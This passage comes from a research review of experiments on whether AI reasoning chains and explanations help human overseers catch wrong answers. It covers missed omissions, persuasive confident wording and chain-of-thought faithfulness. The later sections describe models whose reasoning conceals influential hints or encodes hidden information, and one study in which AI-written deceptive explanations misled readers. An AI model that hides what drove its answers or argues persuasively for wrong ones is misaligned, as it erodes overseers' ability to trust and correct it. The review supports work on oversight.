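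These results don't establish that reasoning chains help. Palod and colleagues give no significance tests with them, and the groups are small. The percentages imply that the answer-only and two-sided groups had 24 people each, so each rate comes from only 96 or 100 judgements. If every judgement were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace group's advantage in d′ over the answer-only group would run from about −0.1 to 0.9, so chance could explain the whole difference. This interval is only a rough guide, because each person made eight judgements and half of all the judgements concerned the same four problems. All four comparisons also use the answer-only group as their baseline, so if those 24 people happened to be poor judges, every kind of reasoning would look helpful.

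Before seeing each AI answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. On problems they said they could not solve, people who saw only the answer judged 46.7% of answers correctly, while those who also saw the trace judged 58.9% correctly. On problems they said they knew immediately, people judged 80.0% correctly without the trace and 63.6% with it. If fluency were the main influence, one would expect the opposite pattern, but the subgroups are too small for a firm conclusion.

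After each judgement, people also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the post-hoc explanations, which another model wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the traces. People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. However, their judgements were correct less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they did not (66.7%). Most of the answers behind the unhelpful traces were wrong, so readers may have taken a confusing trace as a warning. But because people rated the trace after judging the answer, some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

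### What the case against an answer adds

For the two-sided explanation, DeepSeek V3 wrote up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong, without being told which was true. In the published example, the AI had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a result, but did not identify any in the solution. Similar warnings could be attached to almost any answer to a calculus problem.

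A general warning might make readers more cautious without helping them find errors, and the results are consistent with this. Compared with the one-sided post-hoc explanation, the two-sided version lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 6, but raised d′ by only about 0.1. If both kinds of error matter equally and people keep accepting answers at these rates, the two-sided version produces more correct judgements only when the AI is right less than about 64% of the time. With a more reliable AI, the additional answers readers reject would include more right ones than wrong ones.

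An organisation might still prefer the two-sided version if accepting a wrong answer would be especially harmful. But the evidence that it helps people catch more errors than a bare answer does is weak. With 24 people in each group, those who saw the two-sided version accepted 45 of 96 wrong answers, and those who saw a bare answer accepted 52 of 96.

### Logic problems

A much larger experiment found that reasoning traces made people do worse. Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems of the kind used in law-school admission tests and required them to consult an AI in a chat window at least once per problem. The researchers chose the problems so that both of their models got five of the ten right.

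| Average | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Confidence when correct minus confidence when incorrect, in points out of 100 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 6.2 |

The result for summaries is the most reliable, because GPT-5 supplied the answers in both the summary and answer-only groups. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Based on the published averages and spreads, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of summaries runs from a loss of about 0.4 problems out of ten to a gain of about 0.2, so a benefit of even half a problem is unlikely, at least for this task. Yet people who saw summaries trusted the AI more and rated the interaction more interesting and enjoyable.

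The lower score with full traces is harder to interpret. That group used gpt-oss-20b, whose errors may have been harder to spot than GPT-5's, and had to press a button to see the final answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped people think for themselves, so the harm from traces may be greater than it appears. That is possible, but people could also move on without pressing it, and so miss the explicit answer that the other groups always saw. The combination of model, trace and button led to lower scores, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the trace.

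People in all three groups overestimated their scores by about two problems. The full-trace group overestimated the most because it solved fewer problems but expected a similar score. Seeing the model's reasons did not help people tell which of their answers were wrong, as the last row of the table shows. Fernandes and colleagues also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower is better. Reporting 50% confidence on every problem, which gives no information about which answers are right, would score 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, scoring 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces.

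People also could not reliably report how carefully they had been checking. Those who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking more while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. An organisation that asks its overseers whether they scrutinise the AI's reasoning may learn little from their answers.

In written comments, 35.3% of the full-trace group described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, and 20.8% described working out their own answer and comparing it with the AI's. In the summary group, the figures were 27.5% and 28.6%. About a tenth of the full-trace group complained of long or confusing text, and some asked the AI to shorten it. People had little financial reason to persist, because the advertised bonus was for correctly guessing their own score, and they earned nothing extra for solving more problems.

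Fernandes and colleagues present this as evidence against Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit theory, which they interpret as predicting that long, effortful explanations reduce overreliance. But in the maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone. The theory therefore predicts little or no benefit from a long trace that many people find tiresome to check.

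### When the reader knows something the AI does not

In both experiments, people and the AI had the same information. Real overseers often have additional information, such as an impression from an interview, and one reason to keep a person in charge is that they can use it to correct the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether displayed reasoning interferes with these corrections.

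Chen and colleagues asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. A formula determined which candidates were good hires from scores for education, experience and personality fit, with personality carrying the most weight. Participants studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision at either stage. For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the personality score. For the last 20, participants had it and knew that the AI did not. The researchers set the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than participants without the personality score and less accurate than participants with it.

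One group saw no reasons, another saw one paragraph of reasons, and a third saw three paragraphs. Without the personality score, people's final decisions agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time with no reasons, 90.0% with one paragraph and 90.7% with three. When people had the score, agreement fell to 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7% respectively, but it was still higher among those who saw reasons. Three paragraphs had about the same effect as one.

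Reasons therefore made people more willing to follow an AI that they knew was missing the most important fact. The effect was larger in the second phase, when people had good grounds to trust the AI less, though this may be partly because agreement in the first phase was already near 90% and had little room to rise. Everyone had already made their own decision about the candidate, so they were not simply using the AI to avoid thinking.

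Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that reasons crowd out people's own knowledge. Their evidence is that the personality score improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasons, but by only 16.2 with brief reasons and 15.0 with longer ones, both statistically significant differences. However, the size of a gain depends on the starting accuracy. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 78.2% without reasons and from 63% to 78% with longer ones, the second gain would be 3.2 points smaller, yet both groups would reach almost the same accuracy with the personality score.

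Something like this probably happened to some extent, because Chen and colleagues report that reasons modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information. That would shrink the later gain even if reasons did no harm in the second phase. It is uncertain by how much, because they report the gains but not the accuracy levels used to calculate them. Showing that reasons made people waste what they knew would require comparing final accuracy in the second phase with and without reasons. A loss is plausible because agreement was higher in that phase, but the difference in gains does not prove it.

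The chains were also more one-sided than a raw trace. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to read like a train of thought in progress. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the longer version and a "clear and unambiguous" decision in the brief one, so any doubts in the original could easily be lost. In one example, the reason given against a candidate is that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and better education. A reader could look up that earlier case and confirm the description without learning that the argument left out personality. This is a serious limitation for an overseer whose main contribution is knowing what the system has missed.

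### Contradictions and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) examined what else in an AI response might alert people to a mistake. Each of 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw an AI answer with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so the explanations were post-hoc.

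The table shows the share of the AI's right answers and the share of its wrong answers that people adopted. The last two columns give the accuracy these rates imply for people using an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and one that is right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
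|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 51.5% | 74.2% |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People also got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. This is much closer to pure persuasion than the result for traces on science problems. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and less curious. When the AI was wrong, 65.3% of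 people who saw a bare answer wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who saw an explanation.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Some people evidently checked the explanations, and several mentioned the contradiction in their comments. The comparison is weak evidence about contradictions in general, because it depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

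Kim and colleagues found that people shown sources accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, which is the effect that reasoning chains are claimed to have. The effect of sources differed significantly between right and wrong answers. A link can help because it lets readers check the AI's argument against something outside it, as Fok and Weld's theory of verification calls for. These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but links in ordinary AI answers may not be.

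Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%. The explanation may have made the links seem less necessary, but the fall in clicking was small and not statistically significant.

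### Length and expressions of doubt

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studies how the wording of an explanation affects belief in an answer. Across its two main experiments, 301 people read AI answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which got 50% to 63% of the questions right.

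Steyvers and colleagues also calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. These probabilities contain some information about whether an answer is right, but users do not normally see them. When people read the models' default explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct, and their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's probabilities did. In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

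When the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explanation can therefore improve judgement even if it gives readers no steps to verify, as long as its tone reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. The experiments compared explanations only with one another, so they do not show whether an explanation is better than none. They do suggest that a uniformly confident summary of a hesitant reasoning trace could leave out useful information about the model's uncertainty.

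### Understanding data

Two experiments with data assistants gave more favourable results, but for a different kind of interpretation. In *The Impact of Chain-of-Thought Display* (Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche, 2025), 84 people used a prototype that answered questions about data. Displaying the chain significantly improved "representational fidelity", meaning how complete, clear, correct and meaningful a picture users get of what the data describe. The results only suggested an indirect benefit for task performance.

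In a larger follow-up, *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026) asked 223 Texans to use an assistant that searched the state's public datasets. Explanations of the assistant's reasoning helped people interpret the data and find information. Unexpectedly, a catalogue of the underlying datasets made it harder for people to interpret the data, perhaps because it overwhelmed those who were not used to raw data.

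These results concern how well people understand the output, such as what a spending figure covers. A chain seems well suited to this because it can show which dataset the assistant searched and how, which the number alone leaves unclear. The results don't show that users would notice if the assistant had searched the wrong dataset. They support showing people the steps of a data query, but they don't conflict with the finding that summaries failed to improve scores on logic problems.

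### Why the results differ

How often the AI is right explains part of the disagreement. With the acceptance rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources alone lead to more correct answers than explanations alone if the AI is right half the time. If it is right 90% of the time, explanations alone do better because they make people more likely to accept any answer, and most answers are then correct. Even with both sources and explanations, people would be right only 74.2% of the time, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. People might behave differently with a more reliable AI, but the calculation shows that which display works better can depend on the AI's accuracy. Chen and colleagues designed their study to produce a similar reversal, with extra agreement becoming risky instead of useful once the AI had less information than the person.

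The task and the reader's knowledge also matter. Palod and colleagues' science problems were so hard that people who saw only the answer were close to guessing, so almost any relevant information could have helped. Their participants knew enough school mathematics and science to follow some steps. In the logic experiment, the question contained everything needed to solve the problem, and people who saw only the AI's answer already solved about one more problem than the AI did. A long trace could distract these people from their own reasoning, which was better than the model's. On the factual questions, readers did not know the facts and could not work them out, so they could check little in an explanation beyond whether it contradicted itself.

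The form of the chain may explain why the three-paragraph hiring rationales only increased agreement, while the raw traces in the science experiment seemed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Raw traces often include second thoughts and repeated checks. If these are more common when the model is wrong, readers can use them as a clue even when they can't follow the mathematics. A chain rewritten to argue only for the answer would lose that clue. This explanation would fit the higher accuracy of people who found a trace unhelpful, and the benefit Steyvers and colleagues found from matching expressions of doubt to the model's confidence.

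This is a hypothesis, and the poor scores with full traces on the logic problems are evidence against any general advantage for raw text. Palod and colleagues did not measure whether the traces behind wrong answers contained more hesitation. A direct test would show one model's raw traces to some people and confident rewrites of the same traces to others, with the final answer visible to everyone. Researchers have also planted errors in reasoning chains and asked readers to find them.

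## Can readers find the mistake in a reasoning chain?

People who accept a wrong answer after reading the reasons for it may have missed the flaw in the reasoning or noticed it and accepted the answer anyway. Acceptance rates don't distinguish these cases, but researchers can do so by planting an error in a chain and asking readers whether the reasoning contains one.

### Errors that readers see and errors they miss

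In the largest such test, *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one moral judgement each. Participants saw an image, a short description of a social situation, a step-by-step chain written by GPT-4V, and the AI's verdict that the conduct was morally acceptable or unacceptable. The researchers left some chains unaltered and inserted one error into each of the others. They created omissions by deleting a step that the verdict depended on and smoothing over the gap, contradictions by rewriting a step so that it conflicted with an earlier one, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supported.

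Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgements. Here d′, calculated from the published rates, measures how well people distinguished each kind of flawed chain from a clean one.

| Chain | People reporting an error | d′ | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
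|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of readers caught a contradiction or an invention. They may do worse in ordinary use, where nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains an error. Omissions were much harder to catch. When a chain had one, six in ten readers reported nothing wrong, and their agreement with the verdict was only slightly lower than that of readers of clean chains.

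Park and colleagues point out that a contradiction or an invention gives readers something on the page to object to, while they can find an omission only by noticing what isn't there. They add that readers may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention, as people do in everyday argument. Those readers will sometimes be right, so the 39.4% probably understates how well people notice gaps that matter.

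### A recommendation with a missing premise

Suppose a lending tool recommends approving a loan and gives these reasons:

1. The applicant takes home €4,000 a month.
2. Repayments on the new loan would be €1,200 a month.
3. That is 30% of take-home pay.
4. The bank's limit for repayments is 35%.
5. The loan is within the limit, so approve it.

A careful loan officer checks the figures against the payslip, the loan terms and the bank's policy, redoes the division, and finds everything correct. But the bank's limit covers repayments on all of an applicant's debts, and this applicant already pays €400 a month on a car loan. Total repayments are €1,600 a month, or 40% of take-home pay, so the bank should decline.

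The conclusion follows only if the applicant has no other debts. The chain never states that premise, so the officer has no sentence to compare with the file. If the tool had written "The applicant has no other debts", the officer could have checked the credit report and found the statement false. If line 4 had given the limit as 25%, the officer could have seen the contradiction without opening the file. The recommendation is equally wrong in all three versions, but a line-by-line check would miss only the omission.

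The officer could still catch the mistake by asking what else must be true for the conclusion to hold, but the list is long. The applicant's job has to continue, the payslip has to be genuine, and the interest rate must not rise too far. Every argument leaves most of its premises unstated, and most of these gaps are harmless. An officer needs knowledge of lending to pick out the gap that matters, and an officer with that knowledge might have looked for other debts without seeing a reasoning chain.

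*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) describes the same problem in AI-generated search answers that left out important context. Apart from a link to the source, nothing on the results page prompted the searcher to look for what was missing.

Telling readers to look for gaps may not solve this. When Park and colleagues gave the error-finding task to AI models, omissions were again the hardest to catch, and the results depended heavily on the instructions. The models caught 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given definitions of the three kinds of error. In both cases, they wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains. When asked specifically about missing premises, they caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged 50% of clean chains. The researchers didn't test these instructions on people. If people respond similarly, definitions of the error types would be worth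 including in overseers' training, while telling overseers to always look for gaps would lead them to doubt many sound chains.

### How often real chains leave something out

Omissions matter partly because models make them often. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the errors in explanations that six image-reading models wrote for 200 scenarios. Omissions were the most common error for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%.

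The paper describes this as a share of all chains, but it is more likely a share of the errors, because a follow-up found errors in only 19% to 26% of GPT-5.2's own chains. Even that range is uncertain. The same classification prompt flagged errors in 20% of chains that people had confirmed to be clean, so false alarms could account for most of it. Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the classifications in a sample, so omissions are probably the most common error in these chains, but their true frequency is unknown.

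Medical summaries show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on AI summaries of patient records and reported missing information more often than invented information. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions and one invention in an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes. The invention described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it. Many of the omissions seem to have been minor, since physicians writing by hand left out the same items 58% of the time.

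These texts condense records and don't argue for a conclusion, but reasoning summaries are also condensed. Readers are least likely to notice errors of omission, such as a step that a summariser drops from a trace.

### Short chains and long ones

Lim and colleagues found that readers did much better at finding visible errors in very short chains. They recruited 50 people through university classes and gave each of them one problem, with GPT-5's solution in six formats. Some versions contained a wrong calculation or a false premise, and participants had to pick the step with the error.

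| Format | Preferred overall | Errors located | False alarms on correct chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plain steps, chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the case | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

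Plain steps did best on both measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, did badly on both. Participants most often named the series of subproblems as the best format for locating errors. It came a close second, but it also led them to see the most errors that weren't there.

These rates come from very few judgements, because each person judged each format only once and only some of the versions contained an error. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, and a difference of three answers is too small to rank the formats on false alarms. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% for plain steps against 57.1% for a plan, is less likely to be due to chance.

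The task was also easier than real oversight, mainly because the chains averaged fewer than four steps. Participants saw the same problem solved six times, often correctly, so a wrong number could stand out against the other versions. The researchers planted no omissions, so "missing reasoning step" was never the correct answer on the form.

Real traces are far longer. *TRACE* (2026) reports average lengths of between 30 and 197 sentences for eight models. A reader who wrongly doubts 2% of sound steps will raise a false alarm on about 8% of four-step chains, which is close to the rate for plain steps in Lim and colleagues' experiment. If the doubts are independent, the same reader will raise at least one false alarm on 87% of hundred-step chains. To avoid that, the reader would need stronger grounds for doubting a step, and would then miss more real errors.

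Readers could save effort by checking only the steps that matter, but they may not know which those are. Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to the answer and scored their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, even though there were only about four steps to choose from.

People who use reasoning models often have trouble with long traces too. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find and diagnose the errors in an example trace. Several complained that it was long, and four said they couldn't follow how the premises led to the conclusions. This was hardest where the model had corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. Hesitation in a raw trace might help readers recognize an unreliable answer, but it also makes the argument harder to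 follow.

### Agreeing with the verdict

Whether people report a flaw also depends on what they think of the conclusion. In Park and colleagues' experiment, half of the verdicts matched the label in the dataset that supplied the scenarios. Participants mostly sided with the dataset. On clean chains, their average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 for verdicts that matched the label and 2.54 for verdicts that did not.

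| People reporting an error | Verdict matched the dataset | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Clean chain | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% |

People reported more errors of every kind when the verdict seemed wrong to them, including errors that the researchers hadn't planted. Disagreement made them more willing to report an error, but no better at telling flawed chains from clean ones. For omissions, d′, which measures that ability, was 1.25 when the verdict matched the dataset and 0.56 when it did not. These figures don't support the conclusion that disagreement makes people read more carefully.

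The comparison is a little unfair to the sceptical readers. A chain that ends in a wrong moral verdict presumably contains a mistake somewhere, even if it has none of the three planted errors. Some of the 27% may have objected to a moral assumption that the researchers didn't count as an error.

The left-hand column shows that when people saw a chain with a missing step and a verdict they were likely to share, 69% reported no error. This is worrying because an overseer could miss a wrong recommendation in the same way if it fits their expectations.

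People who missed a planted error rated the verdict almost as highly as people who had read a clean chain (4.08 against 4.21), while those who reported one gave it 3.30. Noticing a flaw probably lowers agreement, but people who already disagreed were probably also quicker to report one. Park and colleagues calculate that 27.5% of people shown an omission missed it and reported high agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for inventions. The figure for omissions is higher in a separate breakdown in the paper (42% with matching verdicts and 35% with the others), so its exact size is unclear.

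### Confident wording and source labels

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the chains. Some used words such as "might" and "perhaps", others used "definitely" and "without doubt", and the rest used neutral wording. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement and trust hardly changed with tone.

Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. But the rates appear to include chains without errors, because they average about 46%, while the average for the three flawed kinds is about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The researchers do report that the effect was strongest for omissions, the errors readers were already most likely to miss.

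A statement of certainty can also change whether people adopt an answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people six factual questions each, with an AI's answer and a step-by-step rationale. The rationale was sound in half of the trials and flawed in the other half. Regardless of whether it was sound, it ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing hesitation, or neither. People adopted the answer in 96% of trials with the confident sentence, 91% with neither and 84% with the hesitant one. It made no significant difference whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or at the press of a button.

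The 12-point gap between confident and hesitant wording is larger than the 8-point gap between sound and flawed reasoning, where people adopted 94% and 86% of answers respectively. Steyvers and colleagues found that expressions of doubt helped people when the doubt matched the model's actual confidence. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the wording was unrelated to the quality of the rationale, but people still responded to it.

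Who people think wrote an argument also affects how they judge its logic. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. On a five-point scale, people rated the fallacious comments 2.53 when they were labelled as written by an AI, 3.35 when they were labelled as written by a person, and 2.40 when they had no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

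A human label therefore made people less critical than they were by default, as did "written by human with AI assistance" (3.37), but an AI label didn't. An overseer might question a chain less after a colleague has pasted it into a case note. Nahar and colleagues also found that people were about equally confident in their ratings whether or not the comment contained a fallacy, so confidence that an argument is sound is a poor guide to whether it is.

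### Does a flaw in the reasons mean a wrong answer?

Finding a mistake in a chain helps an overseer only if it leads to a better decision about the recommendation. Adoption fell from 94% to 86% in Sun and colleagues' experiment, but the example they print suggests that the drop isn't evidence of better decisions. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answers that it is not. The flawed rationale first places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and ends with the right conclusion.

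Anyone who knows where Miami is can spot that mistake and still accept the answer, so the 86% doesn't show that readers overlooked the flaws. If the other questions worked the same way, everyone who rejected an answer because of its rationale rejected a right answer, and the 8-point drop would be underreliance. The experiment shows that people respond to bad reasons, but it can't show whether bad reasons help them catch wrong answers.

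One participant said of the rationale, "It shows me if the answer it provided is hiding any context." That confidence is probably misplaced, because people rarely noticed omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment.

Park and colleagues' own results suggest the same drawback. They planted errors equally often in the reasoning for right and wrong verdicts, so an error gave no evidence about whether the verdict was right. Yet inventions lowered readers' agreement from 5.86 to 4.68 for verdicts that matched the dataset, and from 2.54 to 2.07 for verdicts that didn't. In real chains, an error is a useful warning only if errors are more common in the reasoning for wrong answers, and neither experiment measured this.

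Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested bad reasons for wrong answers. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and people could revise their ratings. About half the participants saw only the label, and the rest also saw an explanation GPT-3 had written to support it.

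Wrong labels alone misled people. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72, as the persuasion account predicts.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this may be partly because of what people already believed. Someone who already doubts a false headline has more room to change their rating when a deceptive explanation contradicts their view than when an honest one confirms it.

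Some readers noticed bad logic. The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was correct. Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. This difference is about as large as the average increase in belief from explanations. It fits Park and colleagues' finding that a minority of readers notice omissions, since an argument with a missing premise is invalid in this sense. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines.

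People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. An old model wrote the explanations, although the researchers selected its better outputs. Current models write more coherent arguments, so readers probably have fewer obvious gaps to notice.

The most favourable evidence comes from law-school admission questions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw explanations from a language model agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. These rates, the highest among the four kinds of support tested, imply an accuracy of about 72.5%, well above the AI's own.

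Bansal and colleagues found the opposite on the same kind of test, where short arguments explaining the AI's answers lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. The newer explanations may have been easier to check. Explanations are also unusually easy to check on admission-test questions, because the passage supplies even the premises that an argument leaves out. Still, readers failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

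## Does a reasoning chain show how the recommendation was produced?

In the experiments so far, readers had to decide whether an answer was right or an argument was sound. But a sound argument may have played no part in producing the recommendation. A reader can't judge a chain's faithfulness from the text alone. Researchers measure it by changing something in the model's input and checking whether the chain reflects the change.

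### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added to a prompt features that were irrelevant to the question but pushed the model towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct option was in the same position in every worked example. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains never mentioned them.

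In later versions, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, such as a line saying that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain acknowledges this. If hints change the answers to 20 of 100 questions, and the chain acknowledges the hint in five of those 20 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 80 questions don't count because the hint didn't change their answers.

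In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint. Young tested 12 models that anyone can download with the same six kinds, using 498 questions. The table shows both earlier results and Young's lowest and highest.

| Model | Influential hints that the chain acknowledged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Chen, Benton and colleagues |
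| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Chen, Benton and colleagues |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young |

Faithfulness therefore varies too much between models for a single rate to describe reasoning chains in general. A model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness rate better than its size did. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, so a longer chain is not a good sign of faithfulness.

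How often chains acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiment, chains acknowledged 53.9% of the influential hints that relied on a model's tendency to agree with people and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

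The figure for agreeing with people is especially concerning for oversight. A recruiter might write "strong candidate" in a file before running a screening tool on it. If that comment sways the tool but the chain covers only the candidate's experience, the recruiter will think the tool has independently confirmed their opinion.

All these rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to agreeableness, two of the methods agreed only slightly more often than chance. The difference between 39% and 39.7% in the table is therefore meaningless, but the gap between 39.7% and 89.9% is too large to dismiss as a product of the classification method.

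A low rate of mentioning planted hints is also more informative than a high one. If a hint changed the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out something that mattered. But a chain that mentions the hint might still misstate how much it mattered, and chains that usually report planted hints may report other influences less often.

The hint test is aimed at only one kind of unfaithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three:

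- **Rationalisation after the fact.** The model has in effect settled on an answer, and the chain supplies plausible reasons for it. Hint tests look for this.
- **Text as scaffolding.** The model needs to write something in order to reach its answer, but the words don't describe the computation that takes place as it writes. Researchers look for this by cutting or corrupting the chain and checking whether the answer suffers as the words imply it should.
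- **Hidden encoding.** The exact choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see. If so, rewording the chain without changing its meaning should make the model less accurate.

### What is known about current models

Hint tests work less well on the strongest models, because hints sway them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem". They quote Anthropic's report on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it lacked "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

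Developers have since published more, but their results can't be directly compared with the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to tell how far faithfulness has improved. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none of them reports tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness tests in its safety reports.

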